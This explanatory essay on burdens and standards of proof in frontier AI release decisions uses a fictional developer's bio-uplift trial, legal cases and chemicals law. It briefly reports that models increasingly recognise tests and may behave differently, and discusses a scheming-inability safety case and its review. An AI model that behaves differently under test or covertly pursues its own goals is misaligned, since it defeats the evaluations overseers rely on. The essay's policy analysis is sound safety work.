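# Standards of proof and three-valued verdicts in AI safety decisions

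## Burdens, standards and verdicts in a deployment decision

Before a company releases a powerful AI model, someone has to decide whether the model is safe enough. The decision-maker may be a board of directors or a regulator (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, might cause severe harm, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The decision-maker works from test results and written arguments, which often do not settle the matter. Courts, drug regulators and forensic laboratories have long had rules for such cases, and AI developers and lawmakers are now writing their own. Two ideas recur in these rules. A *standard of proof* fixes how strongly the evidence must support a claim before the claim counts as established. A *three-valued verdict* is a finding of pass, fail or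 inconclusive, where inconclusive means that the evidence meets the standard for neither a pass nor a fail.

Ashgrove, a fictional developer, has trained a new model and wants to offer it to the public. Its safety team worries that the model could help novices, people with some science education but little laboratory experience, carry out a hazardous biology task. The team recruits novices as volunteers and gives them a harmless stand-in for the task. Half use the model with its refusals switched off, and half use an ordinary web search. More of the volunteers with the model succeed, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance and large enough that the model may really have helped. The launch date is close, and the team cannot honestly report either that the model helps novices or that it doesn't.

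### What the decision-maker has to go on

Ashgrove's trial is a *dangerous-capability evaluation*, a test of whether a model has knowledge or skills that could do serious harm. Some evaluations are sets of exam questions and others are simulated jobs. In *red-teaming*, people or automated systems act as attackers to find weaknesses. An *uplift trial* measures how much a model helps people. Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices on its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. All these tests only approximate real-world conditions, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a newer problem, which is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently.

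A score means little without a *capability threshold*, a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's threshold for biology and chemistry, as METR quotes it, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats. Anthropic's, in the version that METR compared, is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain biological or chemical weapons and use them. Neither threshold gives a number, and Ashgrove's reads much like OpenAI's, so the team had to choose a trial result to represent it. A prudent team chooses a result somewhat below the level of real concern, and the gap between the two is called a *safety margin*. A developer has *ruled out* the capability when it shows, to the required standard, that its model lies below the threshold.

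A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues divide it into objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments (why the system meets the objectives), evidence (what supports the arguments) and scope (the conditions under which the case holds). The developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and then it goes to whoever decides. Reviewers look for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim. One defeater for Ashgrove is that paid volunteers may try less hard than a real attacker would. The system is presumed unsafe until the arguments are convincing.

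A developer's *frontier safety policy* sets out when to test and what to do with the results. METR counted twelve companies with a published policy at the end of 2025. Nine of them set capability thresholds, and nine state conditions for halting a deployment. The policies consist mostly of if-then commitments: if a model reaches the threshold, then the company adds certain safeguards or holds the release. A policy covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system. Complying with a policy also does not guarantee that a model is safe. As Buhl and colleagues point out, a safety case that relies on a policy has to explain why a model below the policy's thresholds is safe enough. Policies also change over time. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while METR's index *Published company policies* lists version 3.1.

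### Two questions, two verdicts

A model may be fit for release because it is too weak to cause the harm in question, or because safeguards adequately prevent people from misusing its ability to cause that harm. The decision therefore involves two questions: is the model below the capability threshold, and if not, are the safeguards good enough? The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers' policies commonly address these questions in that order, with a capability evaluation before safeguards are applied and an analysis of the remaining risk, or a safety case, afterwards.

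The model's ability and its safeguards need separate evidence. Ashgrove's trial tests only ability, so the team switched off the model's refusals. To judge the safeguards, Ashgrove would have to have red-teamers attack its filters and monitoring, and check that thieves could not copy the model itself. People who confuse the two questions draw bad inferences. If a model refuses every hazardous request in a test, that is evidence that the refusals work on those requests, but the model may still have the hazardous knowledge.

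If the verdict on the model's ability is inconclusive, Ashgrove can still treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold and try to show that the safeguards suffice, as several real developers did in 2025.

### Claim, burden, standard, verdict, default

Two people can agree on every fact in Ashgrove's trial and still quarrel about the launch, because five separate things are open to dispute.

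The *claim* is the sentence that somebody has to prove. "The model gives novices no meaningful help" and "the model gives novices meaningful help" are different claims. "The model is safe to release" is a third, and covers far more than biology. Small differences in wording change what counts as evidence. OpenAI's threshold measures help against the tools available in 2021. Ashgrove's comparison group searched today's web, with AI-written answers built in, so the trial would probably understate the model's help as OpenAI defines it.

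The *burden of proof* determines which party loses if the claim is not established. This includes cases where "the answer is simply too difficult to find", according to the Black's Law Dictionary passage reproduced in New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* Lawyers distinguish the burden of production, which is the duty to present evidence, from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The two can fall on different parties. In some American jurisdictions, as the legal summary *§ 4.05 Key Points* explains, a defendant who pleads self-defence must first produce evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it. An AI law could likewise require the developer to provide its test results but place the burden of persuasion on the regulator. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S.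 Supreme Court took the burden of persuasion to be the ordinary meaning of "burden of proof" in the federal law on agency hearings. It is also the meaning that matters to Ashgrove, whose evidence has already been presented.

The *standard of proof* is separate from the burden, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) shows. The law placed the burden on an employer, a food distributor, to show that its sales representatives were exempt from overtime pay. The dispute before the justices was over how strong that showing had to be. The trial court had required "clear and convincing evidence" and found against the company. The justices held that the usual civil standard, preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), was enough, and they sent the case back. They wrote that the usual standard makes sense because it lets both sides share the risk of error about equally.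 A stricter standard puts more of that risk on the party with the burden. How strict the standard should be for an AI model depends on how bad each kind of error would be, and there is a formula for calculating it.

The *verdict* is the finding on the claim, and Ashgrove's is inconclusive. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, note that a judge may not decide a case by answering *non liquet*, "it is not clear", and that legal systems use burden-of-proof rules to resolve cases with insufficient evidence. A testing team can give that answer, and should when it is true. The executive who signs off the launch is closer to the judge's position, because they must either release the model on the planned date or hold it back.

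The *default* is what happens to the model if nobody meets the burden of proof. Saying that the developer loses does not specify the default, because Ashgrove might have to shelve the model, offer it only to vetted customers, or release it to everyone behind stronger safeguards. Whoever writes the rules has to choose. Under a comparable rule in American special-education law, a disabled child stays in the current placement while the parents and school district argue over the child's schooling. Justice O'Connor (2005) observed in the Supreme Court's opinion in *Schaffer v. Weast* that Congress could have given the child the parents' preferred placement in the meantime, but did not.

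### The same result under two burdens

Courts rarely come closer to a controlled experiment on the burden of proof than in *Schaffer v. Weast*. Brian Schaffer's parents thought the plan his Maryland school district offered him was inadequate, so they enrolled him in a private school and sought compensation for the cost. After three days of evidence, an administrative law judge called the case close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the district. A federal court then placed the burden on the district. The administrative judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on the parents because they were the party seeking relief.

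The burden of proof in Ashgrove's trial can be assigned in the same two ways. The company's policy could require the launch team to prove that the model is below the threshold, or it could let a launch proceed unless an objector, perhaps the company's own safety team, proves that the model has reached it.

| | Launch team must prove "below the threshold" | Objector must prove "threshold reached" |
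|---|---|---|
| Trial result | More novices succeed with the model, but luck could explain the gap | Identical |
| Verdict | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Who loses | The launch team | The objector |
| Default | No release without stronger safeguards | Release as planned |

The burden of proof matters more when the standard is stricter. O'Connor thought it would seldom matter because very few cases end in an exact tie, which is a fair point about a court that asks only which side is more likely to be right. If each side has to prove its claim strongly, the burden also decides every case where the result favours one side but not strongly enough to meet that standard. Ashgrove's result is one of these cases, since it leans towards the model being some help but is inconclusive.

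### False clearance and false alarm

Ashgrove could err in two ways. A *false clearance* clears an unsafe model, and a *false alarm* withholds or restricts a safe one. If objectors carry the burden of proof, Ashgrove releases the model when results are inconclusive, and some of those releases will be false clearances. If the launch team carries it, Ashgrove restricts the model instead, and some of those restrictions will be false alarms. The public bears most of the harm from a false clearance, while a false alarm costs the company revenue and deprives users, including biologists doing legitimate work, of a useful tool. Moving the burden reduces one error but increases the other, so Ashgrove needs better evidence to reduce both.

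Confusing "not shown to be dangerous" with "shown to be safe" can easily lead to a false clearance. The first means only that nobody has established danger, while the second means that somebody has established safety. Suppose the trial had found no gap, and Ashgrove announced that its tests had turned up no sign of dangerous help. The announcement would be true, but it would not establish safety, since a company that ran no tests could also say it had found no sign of danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that a red team's failure to find risks does not imply that the risks are low, particularly if the team had little access or few resources.

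Sometimes, though, a clean result is good evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that the strength of this evidence depends on how differently a dangerous model and a safe one would perform on the test. If a dangerous model would misbehave often, a clean result on a test of modest size is strong evidence, and can even outweigh a single observed failure. If the harm would surface very rarely, a clean result is weak evidence on any test of practical size. Kaur compares the early days of drug approval, when regulators read the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. Thalidomide was among the failures that followed, and medicine responded by requiring trials large enough to support the claims made for them. Ashgrove's trial would have a similar weakness if the task were so hard that the volunteers would have failed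 even with a dangerous model's help.

Outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case raised a more basic objection. DeepMind had argued from test results that its model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) replies that the tests measure behaviour on particular tasks, while the claim is that the model lacks an underlying ability. The reviewers argue that when nobody can inspect a system's workings, behavioural tests alone cannot give the assurance that a high-stakes release needs. This is stricter than Kaur's position, but the two differ mainly over common harms, where Kaur gives real weight to tests that find no problem. Weapons assistance may well be a rare harm, where they differ less. A clean trial at Ashgrove would support the claim that its volunteers got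 no detectable help from the model on the set task in the time allowed, but Ashgrove's threshold is about novices in general.

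## Deciding who has to prove what

An inconclusive result like Ashgrove's counts against whichever side carries the burden of proof, so the choice of who carries it often decides whether the model is released. The burden could go to the side that holds the evidence or the side that creates the risk. It could also depend on which error would be worse or which side can prove its claim at all, but for an AI model these four criteria conflict.

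### Reasons for putting the burden on one side

A developer has the model, the training records and its own test results, while a regulator mostly sees what the developer hands over. If the regulator had to prove danger unaided, a developer could win by running few tests and sharing little of what it found. This is a good reason to make developers produce evidence, but a weaker reason to make them lose every close case, because both sides can read the results once they are available. Governments also know things that developers don't. An intelligence agency may know which steps in making a weapon real attackers usually fail at, and Ashgrove's safety team can't easily find that out.

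Ashgrove chose to build the model and will collect the revenue, but strangers will bear most of the harm if it helps somebody make a weapon. It seems fair that whoever imposes a risk on others should have to justify it, but a regulator who keeps a useful product off the market also imposes a risk, on the people the product would have helped. The rule in *Schaffer v. Weast*, that the party seeking relief carries the burden of proof, is little help here, because that party is the developer if releasing a model requires a licence and the regulator if it doesn't.

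How bad each error is depends on the harm in question. A false clearance that helps an attacker kill thousands of people is far worse than a false alarm that delays a product by a few months. It is also harder to undo, particularly if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because nobody can recall them. The developer should therefore bear the burden of proof on weapons assistance, but a regulator who wants to stop the release of a feature that drafts better emails should have to say why.

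The difficulty of proof is a reason to put the burden on the objector rather than the developer. An objector needs only one sound trial to show that a model can help novices, while Ashgrove would have to account for every novice, every way of asking and every tool that someone might later connect to the model to show that it can't. However, an objector without access to the model can't run that trial. A rule-maker can also ask the developer for something narrower that is easier to prove, such as a specified result in a trial of a specified size.

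### Three chemicals laws

Legislators have tried several ways of dividing the burden of proof for industrial chemicals, where companies also know their products better than regulators do. The US Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976 and rewrote much of it in 2016. The European Union adopted REACH in 2006.

| Law | Who has to show what | Default |
|---|---|---|
| TSCA, 1976 | The regulator must show an unreasonable risk, and that no milder measure would do | The chemical stays on sale |
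| TSCA after 2016, new chemicals | The regulator must make a finding on risk before production starts | The chemical waits, or goes on sale with restrictions |
| REACH | The company must supply safety data | No sale |

Under the 1976 act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed some evidence of risk before it could order a company to gather more. In *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA*, a federal appeals court accepted that a "more-than-theoretical" basis for suspecting harm was enough. That is a low standard, but a regulator may have trouble meeting it for a chemical that nobody has studied. Companies had little reason to run studies voluntarily, because an untested chemical could stay on the market.

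The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Toxic Substances* (1990) that EPA had complete test data for only six of more than 60,000 chemicals. By 2006, GAO found, EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when its reviews began. GAO reported in 2009 that companies were also introducing about 700 new chemicals a year, which the law did not require them to test for toxicity. *Chemical Regulation*, GAO testimony from 2013, states that EPA had banned or limited only five existing chemicals or classes of chemicals by 2005. EPA took three to five years to finalise a rule ordering tests, and companies then needed about two more years to carry them out.

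Asbestos was the best-known failure, even though EPA had plenty of evidence of harm. EPA spent ten years on its asbestos rule, and a panel it appointed reviewed over a hundred studies. In 1989 the agency banned most products containing asbestos, estimating that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. A federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck down the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

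The judges accepted that asbestos is toxic, but held that EPA had to justify its claim that the banned products posed an unreasonable risk. They also held that EPA carried a heavier burden for a ban than for a milder rule, because the act called for the "least burdensome" adequate measure. EPA had compared a total ban with taking no further action. The judges wrote that it should have started with the mildest option and worked upwards, calculating costs and benefits at each step. Some of EPA's own figures also weakened its case. Banning asbestos pipe, for instance, would have saved about three lives, at a cost of $43 million to $76 million each.

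EPA had also banned some products that had no substitute yet, and promised waivers if none appeared. The judges objected that a company seeking a waiver would have to convince EPA, although Congress had made the agency responsible for justifying the ban. An AI law could shift the burden in the same way by banning a class of models and inviting developers to apply for exemptions.

After the ruling, the EPA never again tried to ban a chemical's use under the original act, as Rothschild (2024) recounts in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review*. The agency lost largely because it had to prove both that asbestos was dangerous and that nothing short of a ban would be enough. An AI regulator would be in a similar position if it had to show that a model was dangerous and that no lighter safeguard would work.

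### After the 2016 reform

Congress dropped the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016 and let EPA order tests without first finding a risk. EPA must still establish an unreasonable risk before it restricts an existing chemical, but a company can no longer start producing a new one until EPA has made a finding. The agency can find that the new chemical presents an unreasonable risk, that it "may present" one, or that it is "not likely" to. The "may present" finding works much like an inconclusive verdict, and the act's default in that case is that EPA must restrict the chemical.

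Most new chemicals get the middle finding, "may present". In roughly the first half of 2026, EPA made only 13 "not likely" findings, and every other completed review ended in "may present", according to *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (Duvall, Carra and colleagues, 2026). Another 571 submissions were waiting in June. GAO found that from 2017 to 2022 the agency typically met its deadline for these reviews less than 10% of the time.

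The chemical industry complains that regulators raise false alarms. In *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D*, Engler (2026) told the Senate on behalf of an industry coalition that EPA restricts any new chemical with more than a low hazard, however much testing the company has done. Companies have therefore stopped paying for tests that cannot change the outcome. In one case he cited, EPA restricted a biodegradable laundry ingredient because someone might release too much of it into water. The company calculated that reaching the level of concern at the known processing site would have taken seven times the ingredient's entire annual production.

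The agency usually received at least 600 notices of new chemicals a year before 2016, but received 156 in fiscal 2025. The number of new chemicals that companies reported starting to make or import fell from 364 in 2015 to 42 in 2025. Engler speaks for companies that want looser rules, and higher filing fees may explain part of the decline. Even so, these figures are a serious reason to worry about a rule under which better evidence rarely leads to a better verdict. In January 2026 a House subcommittee debated a draft bill that would change the criteria for regulating both new and existing chemicals (Bloomberg Law, *Lawmakers, Witness Clash Over Draft Bill Revising Chemicals Law*, 2026).

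Courts have recently faulted EPA both for a decision to regulate an existing chemical and for a decision not to. Duvall and colleagues report that in May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, found that EPA lacked substantial evidence for its decision *not* to regulate some sources of a flame retardant called decaBDE. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that in September the Fifth Circuit threw out EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, citing legal errors and a lack of substantial evidence. A regulator may therefore have to justify a decision not to restrict something as well as a decision to restrict it.

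EPA issued a new asbestos ban in 2024, covering chrysotile, the type still in use. The ban survived a Fifth Circuit challenge in November 2026, and *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) calls it the first asbestos ban under the act to outlast an appeal. But the judges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026) never decided whether EPA had proved its case. The ban stood because none of the challengers, who included industry groups and health campaigners, showed that it injured them, as anyone challenging a rule in federal court must do.

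### "No data, no market"

REACH puts the initial burden of producing evidence on the company. A firm that makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance a year may not sell it without registering it and supplying safety data. When the ten-year phase-in for existing chemicals ended in 2018, companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations, according to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?*. Several companies can register the same substance, so the registrations cover fewer substances than that, but still far more than American regulators got data on by ordering tests one chemical at a time.

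A registration shows that a company has filed data, but the data may be poor. In its review of 2021 to 2025, the European Chemicals Agency concluded that the system was generally effective but still had significant problems with data quality, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026). EU Chemicals Platform's *Sectorial reports* notes that many substances have not yet been fully evaluated. Some companies do not register their substances at all. Inspectors who checked imports found no registration for one in three substances in mixtures, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026).

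REACH also shifts less of the burden of proof to companies than its slogan suggests. Companies must produce the data, but authorities who want to restrict a registered substance generally still have to show that its risk is unacceptable. The main exception is a list of especially worrying substances, for which companies must seek permission and justify continued use.

An AI law could adopt this division fairly easily by requiring test results before release and leaving the regulator to argue for a restriction. Requiring the regulator's approval before every release would protect the public better against false clearance, but the regulator would have to be much faster than the EPA has been, because AI developers now replace their leading models within months.

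### The precautionary principle

REACH rests in part on the *precautionary principle*, the idea that governments should act against a serious threat before scientists are certain about it. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak form. It states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out the argument that nobody may act until the harm is certain, but it doesn't place the burden of proof on anyone. The strong form, as in the Wingspread Statement that a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners drew up in 1998, places that burden on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. A regulator could restrict Ashgrove's model on an inconclusive trial under the weak form, while under the strong form Ashgrove would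 have to show that the model was safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Regulation carries its own risks, so if every risky step needs proof of safety, regulation does too. Sunstein thought the principle appears to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. In the asbestos ban, for example, EPA declined to weigh the dangers of substitutes, some of them known carcinogens, and the Fifth Circuit judges complained that the ban might increase the risk of injury. Similarly, a regulator who blocks a careful company's model may send its users to a careless competitor.

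Philosophers have replied by narrowing the principle. Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that guarding against the worst outcome makes sense when there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the decision-maker cares relatively little about what they give up by playing safe. Sunstein also accepted a version confined to catastrophes. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), added a consistency test, under which a precaution fails if the same version of the principle, applied with the same standard of evidence, would also count against that precaution.

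A version of the principle limited to plausible routes to mass death would justify withholding Ashgrove's model if it could assist with weapons, but would not justify releasing it to avoid losing a few months' sales. If the model were also the best hope of designing a vaccine during a pandemic, the principle would not settle the question, and someone would have to compare the danger of releasing the model with the danger of withholding it. The narrow version therefore avoids the paradox in ordinary cases, but it does not support a general rule that developers must prove every model safe against every harm.

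### Should AI companies have to prove safety?

The paper *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposed that AI developers should have to show that risks stay below an acceptable level, as developers in mature high-risk industries such as nuclear power do. The proposal covers only advanced, high-risk systems. Regulators would choose categories of risk and set a ceiling for each. The paper's illustrative ceilings include 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock, though it does not specify whether these are chances per model or per year. To show that their risks were below the ceilings, developers could draw on the model's behaviour, its internal workings and how they trained it, as well as on company practices such as protection against theft.

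Supporters of this approach were reacting to the habit of treating a model as safe whenever testers had found no danger. That habit puts the burden of proof on a small group of people with limited time and access.

Critics answered that nobody knows how to prove a large AI model safe, so the rule, taken literally, would ban AI development. They thought a looser reading would be little better, because officials might demand thousands of pages that only the largest companies could afford to write, or proof of something narrow with little bearing on safety, such as that a model never uses a certain slur. The state of the science in 2024 gave the critics considerable support. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) judged methods for assessing the risk of general-purpose AI too immature for good quantitative analysis. *Affirmative safety* itself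 conceded that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that there were few formal guarantees.

The usual reply is that "proof" here means what it means in court, evidence that meets a stated standard, which is why some people prefer the term "burden of evidence." The proposal requires risk below a ceiling, not zero risk. This answers the literal objection but leaves a practical one. If a developer has to show a risk below 1 in 100,000 with methods that cannot measure risks that small, the rule amounts to a ban on high-risk models until the methods improve. A rule with a more modest standard or a narrower claim need not have that effect.

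Other critics noted that the US Food and Drug Administration has drawn blame for keeping safe and effective medicines from patients. Defenders replied that it has also drawn blame for approving drugs too readily, as one would expect of a regulator that can make serious errors in either direction. Some suggested aviation as a better model, since few passengers complain of too much safety. But excess caution in aviation mostly costs money, whereas withholding a medicine can lead to deaths, and an AI model that speeds up medical research is closer to the medicine. Another worry was that strict rules would hold back careful developers and let careless ones go first. Anthropic has since made some of its commitments depend on what its competitors do.

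Some advocates now accept the word "ban". In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely. This puts the burden of proof on developers and makes prohibition the explicit default, but it applies to systems more capable than anything Ashgrove plans to release. The 2026 dispute over Google DeepMind's scheming safety case was narrower, because DeepMind had already accepted the burden and its reviewers questioned only the evidence.

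## Setting the level of confidence required

A developer that accepts the burden of proof, as Google DeepMind did, still needs to know how strong its evidence must be. American courts use several standards of proof, from weak ones for brief, mild measures to strong ones for punishment. Judges rarely attach numbers to these standards, but decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can be used to calculate one from the harm that each kind of error would do.

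### The legal ladder

A police officer needs *reasonable suspicion* to stop someone briefly and pat them down for weapons. This standard grew out of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). An arrest or a search for evidence requires *probable cause*. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Court described probable cause for a search as a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime in a particular place, and doubted that a precise number would help. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), Justice Thomas placed reasonable suspicion below both probable cause and the ordinary civil standard.

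Both standards let the police take a step that may produce better evidence, without settling whether anyone committed a crime. An AI regulator could likewise order tests based on a suspicion too weak to justify a ban, much as the EPA could for chemicals.

*Preponderance of the evidence* (more likely than not) is the default standard in civil suits. The U.S. Supreme Court listed three main exceptions in the overtime case *E.M.D. Sales*: when a statute requires a stricter standard, when the Constitution requires one, and when the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual, such as removing their citizenship. The workers in that case wanted a stricter standard partly because their employer controlled much of the evidence. The justices replied that employers also hold most of the evidence in discrimination suits, where the ordinary standard applies. By that reasoning, a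 developer's control over its test results does not justify raising the standard.

The next standard up is *clear and convincing evidence*. Frank Addington's mother asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He conceded that he was mentally ill but denied that he was dangerous, and he argued the state should have to meet the criminal standard. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court chose this intermediate standard instead. Preponderance would have made Addington share the risk of error equally with the state, although he had far more to lose. The criminal standard might have required more certainty than psychiatry could provide.

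The U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970) made the criminal standard, *proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, an explicit constitutional requirement. A New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112. The judge conceded that the evidence might leave a reasonable doubt, but state law required only a preponderance of the evidence, and the boy faced up to six years in a training school. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Harlan wrote separately that the choice of standard should reflect how bad each kind of error is for society, and that convicting an innocent person is far worse than acquitting a guilty one.

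### What the words mean in numbers

Researchers have asked judges to translate these phrases into percentages. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, surveyed federal judges and got between 164 and 175 usable answers for each phrase below. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports answers to similar questions from 124 judges, nearly all from state courts, collected between 2007 and 2012. The last column gives the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically fall from the average.

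| Standard | Typical use | Average, McCauliff | Average, *Legal Standards By The Numbers* | Standard deviation in the later survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Brief police stop | 30% | 42% | 22.5 points |
| Probable cause | Arrest or search | 45% | 50% | 16.6 points |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Civil suit | 55% | 54% | 5.4 points |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Indefinite commitment | 75% | 73% | 10.6 points |
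| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 90% | 90% | 7.0 points |

Judges' average figure for the criminal standard barely changed in thirty years, but individual judges disagreed. Twenty-one of McCauliff's 171 judges put the standard at 100%, which no evidence could meet. In an earlier poll of ten federal judges in New York, the answers ranged from 76% to 95%, and one judge refused to give a number. Another judge put "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence at 90% and proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 85%, although the law treats the second as the higher standard.

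Lay people see less difference than judges do between the civil standard (preponderance) and the criminal standard (reasonable doubt). In a study from around 1970, described in *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, judges rated preponderance at 6.1 out of 10 and reasonable doubt at 8.9, while jurors gave 7.3 and 7.9. *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains* (Hartsough, Ginther and colleagues, 2025) measured how people apply the standards rather than how they define them. Its 5,468 participants read a short story with evidence of varying strength and made a yes-or-no decision. In legal stories, half of the participants said yes once the evidence reached about 83% under the reasonable-doubt instruction and 61% under preponderance. In stories about medicine, science or finance, the thresholds under the same instructions were 66% and 52%. An AI company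 that used the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" in its safety policy might therefore get a much weaker standard than a court would apply.

The phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" may also shift the burden of proof to the defendant. Solan, in *Refocusing the Burden of Proof in Criminal Cases*, argues that the usual instruction focuses jurors on whether the defendant can offer an alternative explanation, which can make conviction easier than under the "clear and convincing" standard. A safety policy that cleared a model unless reviewers could name a reasonable doubt would similarly shift the burden to the reviewers.

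Stating the standard as a number reduces some of this confusion. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* (1990) reports that plaintiffs won less often as the standard became stricter, but only when the instructions expressed it as a probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reserves "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but members of the public took it to mean roughly 65% to 75%. Readers understood best when they saw the phrase and the number together. A frontier safety policy that asks for "high confidence" could likewise state the probability it means.

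Many judges dislike putting a number on reasonable doubt. An appeals court in Washington, D.C., once overturned a robbery finding because the only witness had rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten, and the dissenting judge called quantifying reasonable doubt a search for "fool's gold". A number can also make a guess look more reliable than it is. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger space shuttle disaster, criticised NASA for turning engineers' subjective judgements into risk figures that ignored the historical record and were absurdly low.

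### The loss-ratio formula

Harlan's opinion cited a 1968 article in which the law professor John Kaplan worked out how the harms of wrong verdicts determine the standard of proof. *The Uncertainty of Proof* restates his rule as saying that a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt times the harm of acquitting a guilty person exceeds the probability of innocence times the harm of convicting an innocent one.

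The same reasoning works for a model. Let P(unsafe) be the probability that the model is unsafe, given all the evidence. Let L_clearance be the loss from a false clearance and L_alarm the loss from a false alarm. Releasing the model has an expected loss of P(unsafe) × L_clearance, and withholding it has an expected loss of (1 − P(unsafe)) × L_alarm. Releasing is better when

P(unsafe) × L_clearance < (1 − P(unsafe)) × L_alarm.

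Adding P(unsafe) × L_alarm to both sides gives

P(unsafe) × (L_alarm + L_clearance) < L_alarm,

and dividing by the sum of the losses gives the rule: clear the model only if

P(unsafe) < L_alarm / (L_alarm + L_clearance).

The limit depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If a false clearance is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the limit is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9.1%. If it is a thousand times as bad, the limit is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

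| L_alarm : L_clearance | Highest acceptable P(unsafe) | Confidence required that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1:10 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 1:100 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 1:1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

If the two possible errors cause equal losses, the civil standard applies. A ratio of 1:10 gives roughly what judges mean by proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and it matches the English jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A ratio of 1:1,000 requires more certainty than the average judge would for a murder conviction. If a developer proved its model safe beyond a reasonable doubt, as judges read the phrase, there could still be almost a one-in-ten chance that the model was dangerous.

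The chance that an unsafe model leads to a catastrophe belongs in L_clearance, not in P(unsafe), because an unsafe model might be on the market for years without anyone using it to build a weapon. Suppose two of Ashgrove's directors agree that there is a 2% chance that the model is unsafe, and that withholding a safe model would cost $20 million. One thinks that an unsafe model would have a 1% chance of enabling an attack that does $20 billion of damage, which makes L_clearance $200 million and the ratio 1:10. The limit on P(unsafe) is then 9.1%, so this director votes to release the model. The other thinks that the chance of an attack is 10% and that it would do $200 billion of damage. That makes L_clearance $20 billion and the ratio 1:1,000, so the limit is 0.1% and this director votes against release.

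The directors may well argue about whether 98% confidence is enough when they actually disagree about how likely attacks are and how much damage they would do. If there is a 2% chance that clearance would be a mistake, granting and refusing it are equally good when a false clearance is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, because 0.98 divided by 0.02 is 49. The directors therefore don't need to agree on the exact ratio, only on whether it is above or below 49.

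The limit depends on whose losses are counted. If Ashgrove expected to pay only $200 million of a $20 billion loss, its limit would be 9.1% based on its own finances but 0.1% if it included losses to the public. This is a strong reason for someone outside the company to set the loss figures. Counting patients who would benefit from faster medical research raises L_alarm, the loss from withholding a safe model, and loosens the standard. If "withholding" only means giving vetted customers the model first, L_alarm is lower and the standard should be stricter.

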